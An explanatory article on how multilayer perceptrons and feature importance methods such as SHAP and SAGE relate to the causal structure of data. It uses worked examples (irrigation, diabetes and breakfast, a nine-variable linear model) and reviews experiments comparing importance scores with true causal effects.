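# Whether a multilayer perceptron uses the causal structure of its training data, and what this means for explaining it

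## What does it mean for a network to use a cause?

A multilayer perceptron is a basic type of neural network that takes a row of numbers, one for each measured variable, and predicts another variable. The measured variables often cause one another. On a farm, for example, watering a field raises soil moisture, which raises the yield. A network that learns to predict yield from both water and soil moisture may rely on soil moisture alone, even though the water started the process.

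This matters when someone tries to explain the network. Feature importance methods give each input a score, and people read the scores both as a description of the network and as a hint about what drives the outcome in the real world. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) mentions epidemiologists who might look for risk factors by fitting a model to patient data and ranking its inputs. If water scores zero in the farm example, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that irrigation does nothing for the crop.

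### Causes as equations

A structural causal model is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term, which stands for everything that wasn't measured. Assuming that the noise terms are independent rules out a hidden variable that affects two of the measured ones. Vowels writes the equations with the assignment sign := as a reminder that they run only from cause to effect and can't be rearranged. For example, soil moisture comes from water, and solving the equation for water would not make water come from soil moisture.

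An arrow from each direct cause to the variable it helps to compute gives the causal graph, in which no path of arrows may lead back to its start. A causal chain is a stretch of graph in which one variable causes the next, which causes the next again. The farm is the shortest chain with something in the middle:

X = noise (water)

M = X + noise (soil moisture)

Y = M + noise (yield)

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the values are deviations from an average field. The variances of independent terms add, so X has a variance of 1, M has 2 and Y has 3. Water is the root cause because none of the other measured variables causes it. Soil moisture is an intermediate, or mediator, because water acts on yield through it.

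An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), an intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant, which deletes every arrow into that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening differs from observing. If a farmer measures the soil and finds M = 2, the field has probably had more water than usual, and the best guess for X is 1. If the farmer forces the moisture to 2 with pumps and drains, the moisture is no evidence about the earlier water, and the best guess for X stays at 0.

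If an intervention raises X by one unit, M rises by one on average, and so does Y, so the total effect of X on Y is 1. If X rises by one while M is held fixed, Y does not change, because X does not occur in the equation for Y. The direct effect is 0. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients. One test model in Vowels has a variable that acts on the target through a single intermediate, with coefficients of −2 and −1, so its total effect is 2.

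A downstream effect is a variable that the target causes. Suppose the farmer sells the crop and the income is Z = Y + noise, where the noise again has variance 1. Income correlates with yield at 0.87, more strongly than soil moisture (0.82) or water (0.58). But setting income from outside, for example by giving the farmer money after the harvest, does not change the yield.

### What the network does

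A multilayer perceptron is a function with many adjustable weights. Each unit in its first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, often max(0, s), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Each further layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and a final weighted sum gives the prediction. With enough units, such a network can approximate almost any function of its inputs. Vowels used two hidden layers of 100 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

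Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This method repeatedly uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the average squared error on the training rows, then moves every weight a small step in that direction.

Training uses the rows of x, m and y and the size of the error, but not the causal graph. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of explanation methods, points out that a cause of the target, an effect of the target and a variable that only shares a hidden cause with the target can all be equally useful for predicting it.

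Of all functions of water and soil moisture, f(x, m) = m has the lowest expected squared error for the farm. Given the moisture, what remains of Y is noise independent of the water, so X gets weight 0 and the remaining error is the variance of that noise, which is 1. A network with two hidden units can represent this function exactly, since m = max(0, m) − max(0, −m). The zero weight on water therefore does not mean that the network was too simple to pick up a subtler pattern.

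Under the most sensible definition, a network uses X if its output changes for some change in x while m is held fixed. This is a property of the function as a whole, so non-zero weights on x are not enough. In a large network, the contributions of many such weights can cancel before they reach the output.

### Four meanings of "important"

When people call a variable important, they may mean that the model uses it, but they may also mean other things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these meanings by what must be true for a feature to have no importance. Its definitions are exact enough to work out by hand for the farm.

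One meaning concerns whether a feature has a causal effect on Y in the world. A feature has no such effect if the distribution of Y stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the feature. Water has a total effect of 1, so it does affect Y.

Statistical association is another, and it can be measured with or without conditioning on other features. Without conditioning, water (X) has a correlation with yield (Y) of 1/√3, about 0.58, and so accounts for a third of its variance. Among fields with the same soil moisture, the correlation is 0. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, treats this choice as a central distinction among the methods. The conditional version measures what a feature adds when the others are already available, and it is usually much harder to estimate.

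"Important" can also mean that the fitted function depends on the feature. This is a property of f alone, not of the data distribution. If f(x, m) = m, water has no importance of this kind at any input. In a nonlinear function, the dependence can vary from place to place, so Raskutti and colleagues define a global version, a version for the neighbourhood of one input, and a version for the slope at a single point. A zero slope at one point is weak evidence about the rest of the function.

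That leaves contribution to accuracy, which they define as the lowest error achievable without the feature minus the lowest error achievable with it. A predictor given soil moisture but not water still reaches an error of 1, so water contributes nothing. A predictor given only water can do no better than f(x) = x, with an error of 2, so soil moisture contributes 1.

| Quantity | X (water) | M (soil moisture) |
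|---|---|---|
| Total effect on Y | 1 | 1 |
| Direct effect on Y | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with Y | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with Y, given the other input | 0 | 0.71 |
| Weight in the best predictor | 0 | 1 |
| Error added by leaving it out | 0 | 1 |
| Error removed by using it alone | 1 | 2 |

Two people can read the X column correctly and still disagree, one reporting that water is unimportant and the other that it matters a good deal.

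Several of the zeros in that column occur together because they describe the *best* predictor, which a trained network only approximates. Suppose that training on a limited sample ends at f(x, m) = 0.9m + 0.1x. The expected squared error is then 1.01, one per cent above the minimum. This network uses water in the sense that its output depends on it, but that dependence makes its predictions slightly worse. Measuring the error on new data would hardly reveal the dependence.

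Conversely, a predictor can depend on a variable that does not cause the outcome. In an example from Martin and Haufe, a doctor uses a blood glucose reading to judge whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise glucose. The breakfast neither causes diabetes nor correlates with it, but including it makes the prediction more accurate, because a large breakfast explains a high reading that would otherwise point to diabetes. The best predictor therefore depends on the breakfast, and for a given glucose reading, more carbohydrates go with a lower probability of diabetes. Someone who interpreted this as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that a big breakfast helps prevent diabetes.

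Which meaning applies can depend on law or policy as much as on statistics. Raskutti and colleagues show that several definitions of algorithmic fairness require a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to have zero importance, each in a different sense. Demographic parity, for example, requires the predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. If X in the chain is a protected attribute, the best predictor does not use it, so it would satisfy a rule against using the attribute as an input. But its predictions badly violate demographic parity, because they depend only on the intermediate variable and therefore correlate with X at 0.71.

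### Dividing the credit: the Shapley value

The last two rows of the table give different answers about what water adds to accuracy. It removes one unit of error if it comes first, and none if soil moisture is already there. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game, takes the average over all orders in which the features can come in. Let D be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the worth of a subset S of them, in whatever unit one cares about. The credit of feature i is

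φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ],

half of what the feature adds alone plus half of what it adds in the company of the other.

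This rule is appealing because it is the only one that meets all five requirements listed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). Among them, the credits must add up to the total gain, two features that always add the same amount must get the same credit, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. The requirements determine how to share v, but not what v should be. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes that choice as often the most consequential one in the procedure.

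A network that takes water and soil moisture as inputs needs both to compute an output, so measuring the contribution of water alone requires filling in a value for soil moisture. This can be a typical value, a random one, or one that fits the known amount of water, and the explanation depends partly on which one is chosen.

SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues introduce, takes v(S) to be the reduction in a model's expected loss when it has the features in S, compared with always giving the average prediction. They fill in the missing features, in the definition at least, with values that usually occur together with the known ones. For the best predictor under squared error, v(S) is then simply the variance of the expected value of Y given the features in S. On the farm this comes to 0 with no features, 1 with water, 2 with soil moisture and 2 with both. Hence

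φ(X) = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0.5

φ(M) = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 1) = 1.5

The two credits add up to 2, the whole reduction in error from 3 to 1. A quarter of the credit goes to X, even though the function does not depend on X. That share depends on how we fill in missing values. If we draw the missing soil moisture without regard to the water, the credit of X falls to 0.

SHAP divides up a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) for one particular row as the prediction one would expect from the features in S. Take a field with x = 2 and m = 1, which got a lot of water and is drier than that would suggest. The network predicts 1. With no features the expected prediction is 0, with the water alone it is 2, with the soil moisture alone it is 1, and with both it is 1. The formula gives

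φ(X) = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1

φ(M) = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 2) = 0

For this field, SHAP as originally defined gives all the credit to the water, which the function does not use, and none to the soil moisture, which it does. Adding the soil moisture raises the expected prediction by 1 if it is added before the water and lowers it by 1 if it is added after, so its average contribution is 0. The split varies between fields, since in general φ(X) = x/2 and φ(M) = m − x/2.

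Apart from scale, the main difference between SHAP and SAGE is that SHAP's calculation doesn't use the true yield. As *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) explains, SHAP measures how far a feature changes a prediction, while SAGE measures whether the feature makes predictions more or less correct. In an extreme case, a badly trained network might output m + w, where w is a column of pure noise with variance 1. SHAP credits that column with the full value of w in every row, because the prediction moves by that much. SAGE gives the column −1, because it adds one unit of error. The methods are otherwise the same, and Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE scores equal the average, over all rows, of SHAP scores computed for the loss instead of the prediction.

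### The model and the world

An explanation can describe either the trained function or the process that produced the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the application. They use bank loans as an example where the explanation should describe the model, because an applicant who has been refused wants to know what would change the output of the bank's formula. They fitted a model of default to records from a lending website, then reset hypothetical applicants' features to the average, one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster when the order came from Shapley values that credit only features in the formula than when it came from values that spread credit over correlated features.

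Their example of explaining the data is a search for the genes behind a drug response. They took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated the response as the summed activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The ranking that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40.

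An explanation that is "true to the data" is not enough to identify causes. Spreading credit over correlated genes helps find causes that a sparse model has dropped, but it also credits genes that merely correlate with those causes. *xplainfi* warns more generally that a feature's importance does not imply that it has a causal effect on the target.

The chain shows why analysing the function more carefully could not remove that warning. Reversing the arrows gives a model in which Y has variance 3, M is ⅔Y plus noise of variance ⅔, and X is ½M plus noise of variance ½, all normally distributed. This model produces exactly the same distribution of rows as the farm, so the best predictor is still f(x, m) = m, and the SHAP and SAGE scores above are unchanged. But in the reversed model X has no effect on Y. Martin and Haufe make the general point that observations alone do not usually determine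 the causal structure, so knowledge of it has to come from somewhere else.

Some methods are designed to estimate causal effects in the world. *FADO* (2026), for example, estimates how the target would respond to an intervention on each column of a table, and is designed to give a score of zero to columns that are not causes. The knowledge it needs beyond the table's data comes from training on a large class of synthetic data-generating processes, so its answers for a real table depend on how well that class covers the process that produced the table.

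Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as the change in the *prediction* under an outside intervention on the feature. Calculating it requires both the function the network computes and the causal equations. For the farm, editing the network's inputs does not reveal this effect, because entering a higher number in the water column does not change the predicted yield. But if the field is given one more unit of water, the soil moisture rises, the farmer measures and enters it, and the prediction rises by one on average.

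## Which variables in a causal chain would a perfect predictor use?

The best predictor of yield on the farm is f(x, m) = m, which gives water no weight. This follows from a fact about squared error that also applies to nonlinear equations, larger graphs and faulty measurements.

### The regression function

The regression function, written μ here, is the mean of the target given all the inputs. For any other function f of the same inputs,

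E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + E[(μ − f)²].

This follows from writing Y − f as (Y − μ) + (μ − f) and squaring the sum, which gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(Y − μ)(μ − f). For any particular inputs, μ − f is a fixed number and Y − μ averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on f, so no function of these inputs can reduce it. The second is zero only if f equals μ at practically every input that the data-generating process produces.

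The slightly wrong predictor mentioned earlier, 0.9m + 0.1x, differs from μ by 0.1(m − x). Since m − x has variance 1, the formula gives an extra error of 0.1², or 0.01.

The joint distribution of the inputs and the target fixes μ, so a perfect multilayer perceptron would make the same predictions as any other perfect model. The architecture, the amount of data and the training procedure only affect how close a real model gets to μ. Martin and Haufe include a similar result for yes-or-no targets. If training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the ideal output is the probability of a yes. Some other losses have a different ideal output. For absolute error, it is the median instead of the mean, although the two are equal on the farm because the noise is symmetric.

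### Screening off

μ does not depend on a variable if the other inputs screen it off, meaning that it adds no information about the target once they are known. Whether they screen it off depends on the paths between the variable and the target in the causal graph, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. Three consecutive variables on a path can form a chain, a fork or a collider.

Water, soil moisture and yield form a chain, X → M → Y. Their joint probability density is p(x) p(m | x) p(y | m). Dividing by the joint density of x and m, p(x) p(m | x), leaves p(y | m), which does not depend on x. This holds for any functions and noise distributions, so even a network that can fit nonlinear relationships cannot use water to improve on the best prediction from soil moisture alone.

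In a fork, one variable causes the other two. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a heavy smoker's tar-stained finger. The stain predicts lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing it off does not lower the risk. If smoking is the only link between the stain and lung cancer, someone who knew exactly how much a person smoked would learn nothing more about that person's risk from the stain.

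In a collider, two variables cause a third, and the rule is reversed. Suppose the farm's income depends on the yield and the crop price, and that yield and price are independent. Among fields with the same income, those whose crops sold at a higher price tend to have yielded less, so knowing the income makes the price informative about the yield. Knowing a consequence of the income, such as the tax paid on it, has the same effect to a lesser degree.

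These rules combine into a test called d-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. It also blocks a path with a collider if it contains neither the collider nor any of the collider's effects. If the set blocks every path between a variable and the target, it screens that variable off from the target. Vowels points out that a regression model conditions on all its inputs at once, which can create dependence as well as remove it.

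### The Markov blanket

A target's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting it. In a causal graph, the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. According to *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020), Judea Pearl introduced the concept in 1988, but no one used it to identify the best set of variables for prediction until years later.

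This follows because the joint density is a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. The target appears only in its own factor and those of its direct effects, so all other factors cancel in the distribution of the target given everything else. The remaining factors involve only the target and the variables in its blanket. If the farmer records water, soil moisture, income and price, the blanket of yield contains the last three but not water.

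Aliferis and colleagues trace specialised methods for finding blankets in data back to *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (Koller and Sahami, 1996). *Towards Principled Feature Selection* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) connected the blanket to an older way of sorting features by relevance. A strongly relevant feature carries information about the target that the other features together don't provide. A weakly relevant feature, such as water when the target is yield, is informative alongside some subset of the other features but redundant once all the others are known. Under the assumptions below, the strongly relevant features are exactly the members of the blanket.

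The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The causal Markov condition.** Given its direct causes, each variable must be independent of everything that it does not itself affect. A hidden common cause of two measured variables can break this.
- **Faithfulness.** The data must contain no independence beyond what the graph implies. The variables in the blanket suffice for prediction without this assumption, but some of them might be unnecessary. If soil moisture followed exactly from water, for instance, either one could replace the other.
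- **A suitable learner and loss.** The learner must be able to represent the distribution of the target given the blanket, and the loss must reward getting that whole distribution right.

Squared error does not meet the last requirement, because minimizing it requires only the correct mean. Suppose some seed varieties have more variable yields than others but the same average yield. Variety is then a direct cause of yield and belongs to the blanket, but μ does not depend on it. Under squared error, a perfect predictor therefore needs at most the variables in the blanket.

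### Faulty and missing measurements

Water gets weight 0 if the network receives the exact soil moisture. A real sensor has some error, so suppose the network has to predict Y from X and a sensor reading R = M + error. The error is independent of everything else and has variance d. Let s be the variance of the noise in the equation for M (s was 1 above).

Since Y = M + noise, the best guess for Y is the best guess for M. Two pieces of evidence bear on M. The amount of water x estimates it with error variance s, and the reading r estimates it with error variance d. The two errors are independent and normal, so the best combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

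μ(x, r) = [ d / (s + d) ] x + [ s / (s + d) ] r.

If both variances are 1, water and the reading each get a weight of one half. The expected squared error is 1.5, compared with 1.67 for the best predictor that uses only the reading. Water is useful because the reading is an effect of soil moisture and is not on the path from water to yield, so knowing the reading does not block that path.

Only the ratio of d to s affects the weights. If s and d are both 0.01, the sensor reading correlates with the true moisture at 0.995. Water still gets a weight of one half, because it is as good a guide to the moisture as the sensor is, but using it lowers the error only from about 1.010 to 1.005. A variable can therefore have a large weight in the ideal predictor and improve its accuracy very little.

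If nobody measures soil moisture, the remaining equations give Y = X + noise, where the noise combines two terms and has variance 2. Water then gets weight 1, which equals its total effect. The formula above approaches the same weight as the sensor gets worse. Changing only the sensor can therefore move water's weight from 0 to 1, while water's effect on the crop stays the same.

### When the inputs include effects of the target

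If the predictor again has the exact soil moisture, it can also take the farm's income, Z = Y + noise, as an input. Soil moisture and income each give an estimate of the yield with an error variance of 1. Weighting these estimates by precision, as before, gives μ = ½m + ½z, and the expected squared error falls to 0.5. Water still has a weight of zero. The weight of soil moisture has halved, although one more unit of it raises the yield by as much as before. If the noise in the income had a variance of only 0.01, soil moisture would have a weight of about 0.01, and the best predictor would depend almost entirely on income, which has no effect on the yield.

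Next, suppose half the variance of the noise in the income comes from the crop price P, which the farmer also records. Subtracting the price from the income gives a more precise estimate of the yield, with an error variance of ½. The best predictor becomes μ = ⅓m + ⅔z − ⅔p. The price has no effect on the yield and does not correlate with it, but its weight is as large as the income's, with the opposite sign.

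| Inputs | Weight on water | Weight on soil moisture | Weight on income | Weight on price | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, exact soil moisture | 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Water, sensor reading (s = d = 1) | ½ | ½ (reading) | – | – | 1.5 |
| Water only | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Water, income | ⅓ | – | ⅔ | – | 0.67 |
| Water, exact soil moisture, income | 0 | ½ | ½ | – | 0.5 |
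| Water, exact soil moisture, income, price | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | −⅔ | 0.33 |

The total effects are the same in every row: 1 for water, 1 for soil moisture and 0 for income and price.

Predicting a cause from its effects is common in machine learning. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of recognising a handwritten digit. The writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that identifies the digit from the image is predicting a cause from its effect. They call this anticausal prediction, and use "causal prediction" for predicting an effect from its cause. Many tasks mix the two. In medicine, for example, risk factors are causes of a disease and diagnostic tests measure its effects (*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption*, 2019).

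The causal direction of prediction affects what the regression function μ represents. In causal prediction, with all the direct causes measured and no hidden common causes, μ is the target's own equation with the noise averaged out. In anticausal prediction, μ also depends on how common each value of the target is. For the farm, the best predictor from income z alone is ¾z, and the ¾ is the variance of yield divided by the variance of income. If a new irrigation system gave every field the same amount of water, the variance of yield would drop from 3 to 2 and the best weight would become ⅔, even though the farm sold its crops as before. The best predictor from soil moisture, f(m) = m, would not change.

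The shape of the best prediction function can also depend on whether the network predicts the effect or the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues consider an effect that equals its cause plus noise, with both the cause and the noise uniformly distributed. The best prediction of the effect is a straight line, but the best prediction of the cause can have bends. If the cause lies between −1 and 1 and the noise between −½ and ½, the best guess for the cause equals the observed effect between −½ and ½, and rises half as fast beyond that. A perfect network would reproduce these bends, and someone who plotted its output could mistake them for thresholds in the causal mechanism.

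### Diabetes and breakfast

The crop price is an example of a suppressor variable, a term from psychology for a feature that helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe note that earlier definitions partly contradict one another. They define a suppressor as a variable in the graph with at least one path to the target that contains a collider.

In their own example, the patient who ate breakfast before a glucose test, the reading is

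G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise.

Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. The carbohydrate intake C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Glucose is a collider because diabetes and breakfast both affect it.

To find the best predictor, first subtract the contribution of the breakfast. The corrected reading A = G − 0.4C has a mean of 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it, and its standard deviation is 10 in both groups. Bayes' rule adds the evidence from this reading, 0.4A − 42, to the logarithm of the initial odds, ln(0.15/0.85) ≈ −1.7. Turning the sum back into a probability gives

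P(Y = 1 | G, C) ≈ σ( 0.4 (G − 0.4C − 109.3) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Martin and Haufe derive the same formula and round the constant to 109.

For a patient with a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is about 66 per cent after an average breakfast (C = 60), 0.3 per cent after a large one (C = 100) and 99.9 per cent after a small one (C = 20). Without the glucose reading, the probability is 15 per cent whatever the patient ate.

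Using breakfast as well as glucose makes diagnosis much more accurate, because breakfast accounts for half the variance in glucose among patients with the same diagnosis. A doctor who always chose the likelier diagnosis would misdiagnose about 5.0 per cent of patients from glucose alone, and about 1.5 per cent from glucose and breakfast together.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a variable important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. That rule would exclude breakfast, which makes sense for someone looking for signs of diabetes, but it would also exclude some direct causes. Suppose two fair coins decide a bet, and the player wins if exactly one lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of the result, but together they determine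 it. *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning* (Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008) uses this structure, known as XOR, as a standard case where faithfulness fails. An explanation of the bet should include both coins, so a lack of correlation with the target is not enough to dismiss a feature.

### How to interpret a zero weight

If a perfect predictor gives X weight 0, the mean of the target does not depend on X once the other inputs are known. On the farm, water gets weight 0 because all of its effect passes through soil moisture. A column of random numbers unrelated to the farm would also get weight 0, so we cannot tell from the weight alone whether a variable affects the target through another input or not at all.

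A weight of 0 indicates that X has no direct effect on the mean only under further conditions. The inputs must include all the other direct causes of the target and none of its effects, and there must be no hidden common causes. Suppose that the farmer waters the more fertile fields more, and that nobody has recorded fertility:

Q = noise (fertility)

X = Q + noise

M = X + noise

Y = M + Q + noise

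All the noise terms again have variance 1. Water still affects yield only through soil moisture, but the best predictor is now μ(x, m) = m + ½x. Water gets a weight of ½ because a heavily watered field is probably a fertile one. If water also directly harmed the crop, with a coefficient of −½, the two contributions would cancel and its weight would be 0.

A non-zero weight does not imply a total effect either. Suppose there is no hidden fertility, but watering washes nutrients out of the soil, so that Y = M − X + noise. One more unit of water raises the yield by one unit through soil moisture and lowers it by one unit directly. The total effect of water is 0, and so is its correlation with yield. But the best predictor is m − x, which depends on water as strongly as on soil moisture.

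Vowels similarly concludes that explanations of trained models, including multilayer perceptrons, can rate a highly correlated cause as unimportant because of regression and the structure of the data, even if the explanation method is not at fault. For the original farm, more training data would only bring the weight on water closer to 0, because the model would approximate μ better. To find out whether irrigation raises the yield, one can instead fit a second model to water alone, which recovers the total effect of 1 if there are no hidden common causes.

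## What do trained networks rely on when causes, intermediates and effects are all available?

A perfect predictor does not use a root cause once it has the exact intermediates, and it often depends heavily on effects of the target. A trained network only approximates that predictor, so it may use the inputs differently. In the clearest test, Vowels generated data from known equations, trained a perceptron on them, then removed inputs and trained again. A later version, *Trying to outrun causality with machine learning* (Vowels, 2024), appeared in *Psychological Methods*.

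### Nine variables with known equations

The model has eight possible inputs and a target, Y. The number in brackets is the standard deviation of each noise term:

C = noise (1)

A = noise (0.8)

K = A + noise (0.1)

X = C − 2A + noise (0.2)

F = 3X + noise (0.8)

D = −2X + noise (0.5)

G = D + noise (0.5)

Y = 2K − D + noise (0.2)

H = 0.5Y + noise (0.1)

The variable of interest, X, has a total effect of 2 on Y, all of it through the intermediate D. The variables F, G and H are side effects of X, D and Y respectively, and A is a common cause that raises K and lowers X.

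Every input correlates strongly with Y: H at 1.00 (rounded), D at −0.94, G at −0.93, X at 0.92, F at 0.91, C at 0.76, A at −0.60 and K at −0.59. K's correlation is negative even though raising K by one unit raises Y by two. When K is high, A is usually high too, which makes X low and lowers Y by more than K raises it.

Vowels drew 10,000 rows, used 60 per cent of them for training, and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a perceptron with two hidden layers of 100 units. Vowels computed the network's importance scores with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many inputs that keep some of a row's values and replace the others with values from other rows. It chooses the replacements without regard to the values it keeps. Vowels averaged the absolute scores over the rows, so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel.

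As a control, Vowels first used a data set in which eight independent variables each affect Y with a coefficient of 1. All the methods gave the eight variables roughly equal scores, so the uneven scores on the second data set are unlikely to come from a general fault in the scoring.

### The four runs

The published equations are enough to work out what a perfect predictor would do in each run. With all eight inputs, there are two separate sources of evidence about Y. The direct causes give the estimate 2K − D, with an error variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The effect gives the estimate 2H, which equals Y plus twice the noise in H, so its error variance is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 as well. The two estimates are equally precise, and the best predictor is their average:

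μ = K − ½D + H.

The other five inputs get a weight of zero. For a linear function, Kernel SHAP scores each input as its weight times its deviation from its average. The average absolute score is therefore proportional to the weight times the input's standard deviation. The table gives this product in standard deviations of Y.

| Inputs left out | Best predictor | Weight × spread | Variance of Y left unexplained | Network's highest scores | Random forest's highest scores |
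|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | K − ½D + H | D 0.72, H 0.50, K 0.30 | 0.3% | D, H, K | H |
| H | 2K − D | D 1.44, K 0.61 | 0.6% | D, K | D, C |
| H, D | 2K + X − ½G | G 0.73, X 0.71, K 0.61 | 2.3% | X, G | G |
| H, D, G | 2K + 2X | X 1.43, K 0.61 | 4.1% | X, K | No clear pattern |

The variables identified by the calculation have the network's highest importance scores. Vowels names only X and G for the third run, but says that K scores as important "as before" in the fourth. Vowels also calls K's importance in the first run doubtful, which fits the calculation that K should have the lowest score of the three.

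The linear regression results are harder to reconcile with the described method. In the first run, the coefficients were high for K and H and lower for D. This matches the raw weights of 1, 1 and −½, but Vowels reports standardising all the data beforehand, which should have put D first. The regression scores were probably in the original units. The discrepancy does not affect which variables have zero weight.

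X scores as unimportant in the first two runs, despite its correlation of 0.92 with Y. It becomes useful when Vowels removes D. G is then like the faulty moisture sensor on the farm. X and G estimate the missing D equally precisely, so the best predictor splits the weight between them, and X gets a weight of 1, half of its total effect. Without G, X gets the full 2.

That last weight equals the total effect only because A and K are still among the inputs. If X were the only input, its weight would be 1.29, which differs from the total effect because X tends to be high when A, and therefore K, is low.

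Accuracy changes far less than the importance scores do. With the three most useful inputs removed, the best predictor still explains about 96 per cent of the variance of Y. The prediction error alone would therefore give little sign that importance had moved from H and D to X.

### How much the scores reveal about the function

Vowels uses SHAP scores to infer what the network relies on. As in the farm example, these scores can credit an input that the function ignores if missing values are filled in to fit the known ones. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes a similar chain, where the root cause gets as much credit as the intermediate even though the function ignores it. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem by filling in missing values independently of the known ones.

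Independent filling creates a different problem. In the data, G differs from D by about 0.5, while each has a standard deviation of nearly 4, so taking G from one row and D from another produces combinations that the equations practically never generate. Training does little to constrain the network's predictions for such inputs, and a high score could partly reflect its behaviour on them. The near-zero scores for X are better evidence, because changing X hardly moved the predictions even for these inputs.

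With 6,000 training rows, sampling error should be small. In a linear regression fitted to the first run's data, the standard error of the weight on X would be only about 0.014. A network is more flexible and could deviate further from the ideal function. Vowels describes just one network for each set of inputs, and all the equations are linear. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary perceptron can end up close to the ideal function, but not how often that happens or whether it also happens with strongly curved relationships.

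### Why the random forest chose other variables

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the rows in two at a threshold on one variable, using the split that lowers the squared error most. By default, scikit-learn, the software library Vowels used, searches all the inputs for each split in a regression forest.

In the first run, H alone leaves an error of 0.040. Adding both K and D could halve this to 0.020, the error of the best predictor. But among rows with the same H, knowing only D lowers the error by 4 per cent, and knowing only K lowers it by 0.3 per cent, because the useful quantity is the combination 2K − D. A tree chooses one split at a time, and a first split on either variable barely lowers the error, just as neither coin in the earlier bet was informative alone. A perceptron's hidden units take weighted sums, so gradient descent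 can adjust the weights on K and D together.

In the second run, with H removed, the forest favours D and C, although C has no direct effect on Y and the best predictor uses K instead. The equations suggest a reason for this result, which Vowels calls "completely unpredictable". K correlates negatively with Y overall but positively among rows with the same D. After a few splits on D, each branch still covers a range of D values, and the two correlations nearly cancel. C correlates positively with Y both overall and among rows with the same D. If the tree has divided D into four ranges, a rough calculation suggests that C can account for about 60 per cent of the remaining variance in Y and K for about 10 per cent. The tree therefore splits on C before K, and C gets credit that would go to K in the best predictor.

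The forest's scores therefore depend on both the causal graph and the order in which its trees split on variables. Vowels concludes that the network's scores are easier to predict from the graph than the forest's, but no more useful to someone who doesn't know the graph. For exploring data, Vowels instead recommends measuring how much information each variable carries about the target on its own, or using algorithms that try to recover the graph. One such algorithm recovered the nine-variable graph, except that it could not orient some arrows and drew a link from A to F instead of from X to F.

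### Five hundred small data sets

*Looking at Explainable AI Methods Through The Lens of Causality* (Ashrafi Asli, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, tested more networks on simpler graphs. Ashrafi Asli generated more than 500 data sets of 10,000 rows each. The target was yes or no, depending on whether a weighted sum of its causes was at least zero. Networks with one, two and five hidden layers reached average accuracies of 94, 97 and 98 per cent.

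The thesis compares each feature's share of the total causal contribution with its SHAP and LIME scores. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one row of data. The examples below come from networks with two hidden layers.

| Other inputs in the data | Feature | Causal share | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the target | Only cause | 1 | 0.007 |
| | Highest-scoring effect | 0 | 0.524 |
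| | Irrelevant columns | 0 | 0.004 |
| Intermediates | Root cause | 0.656 | 0.007 |
| | Highest-scoring intermediate | 0.147 | 0.638 |
| | Irrelevant columns | 0 | 0.004–0.005 |
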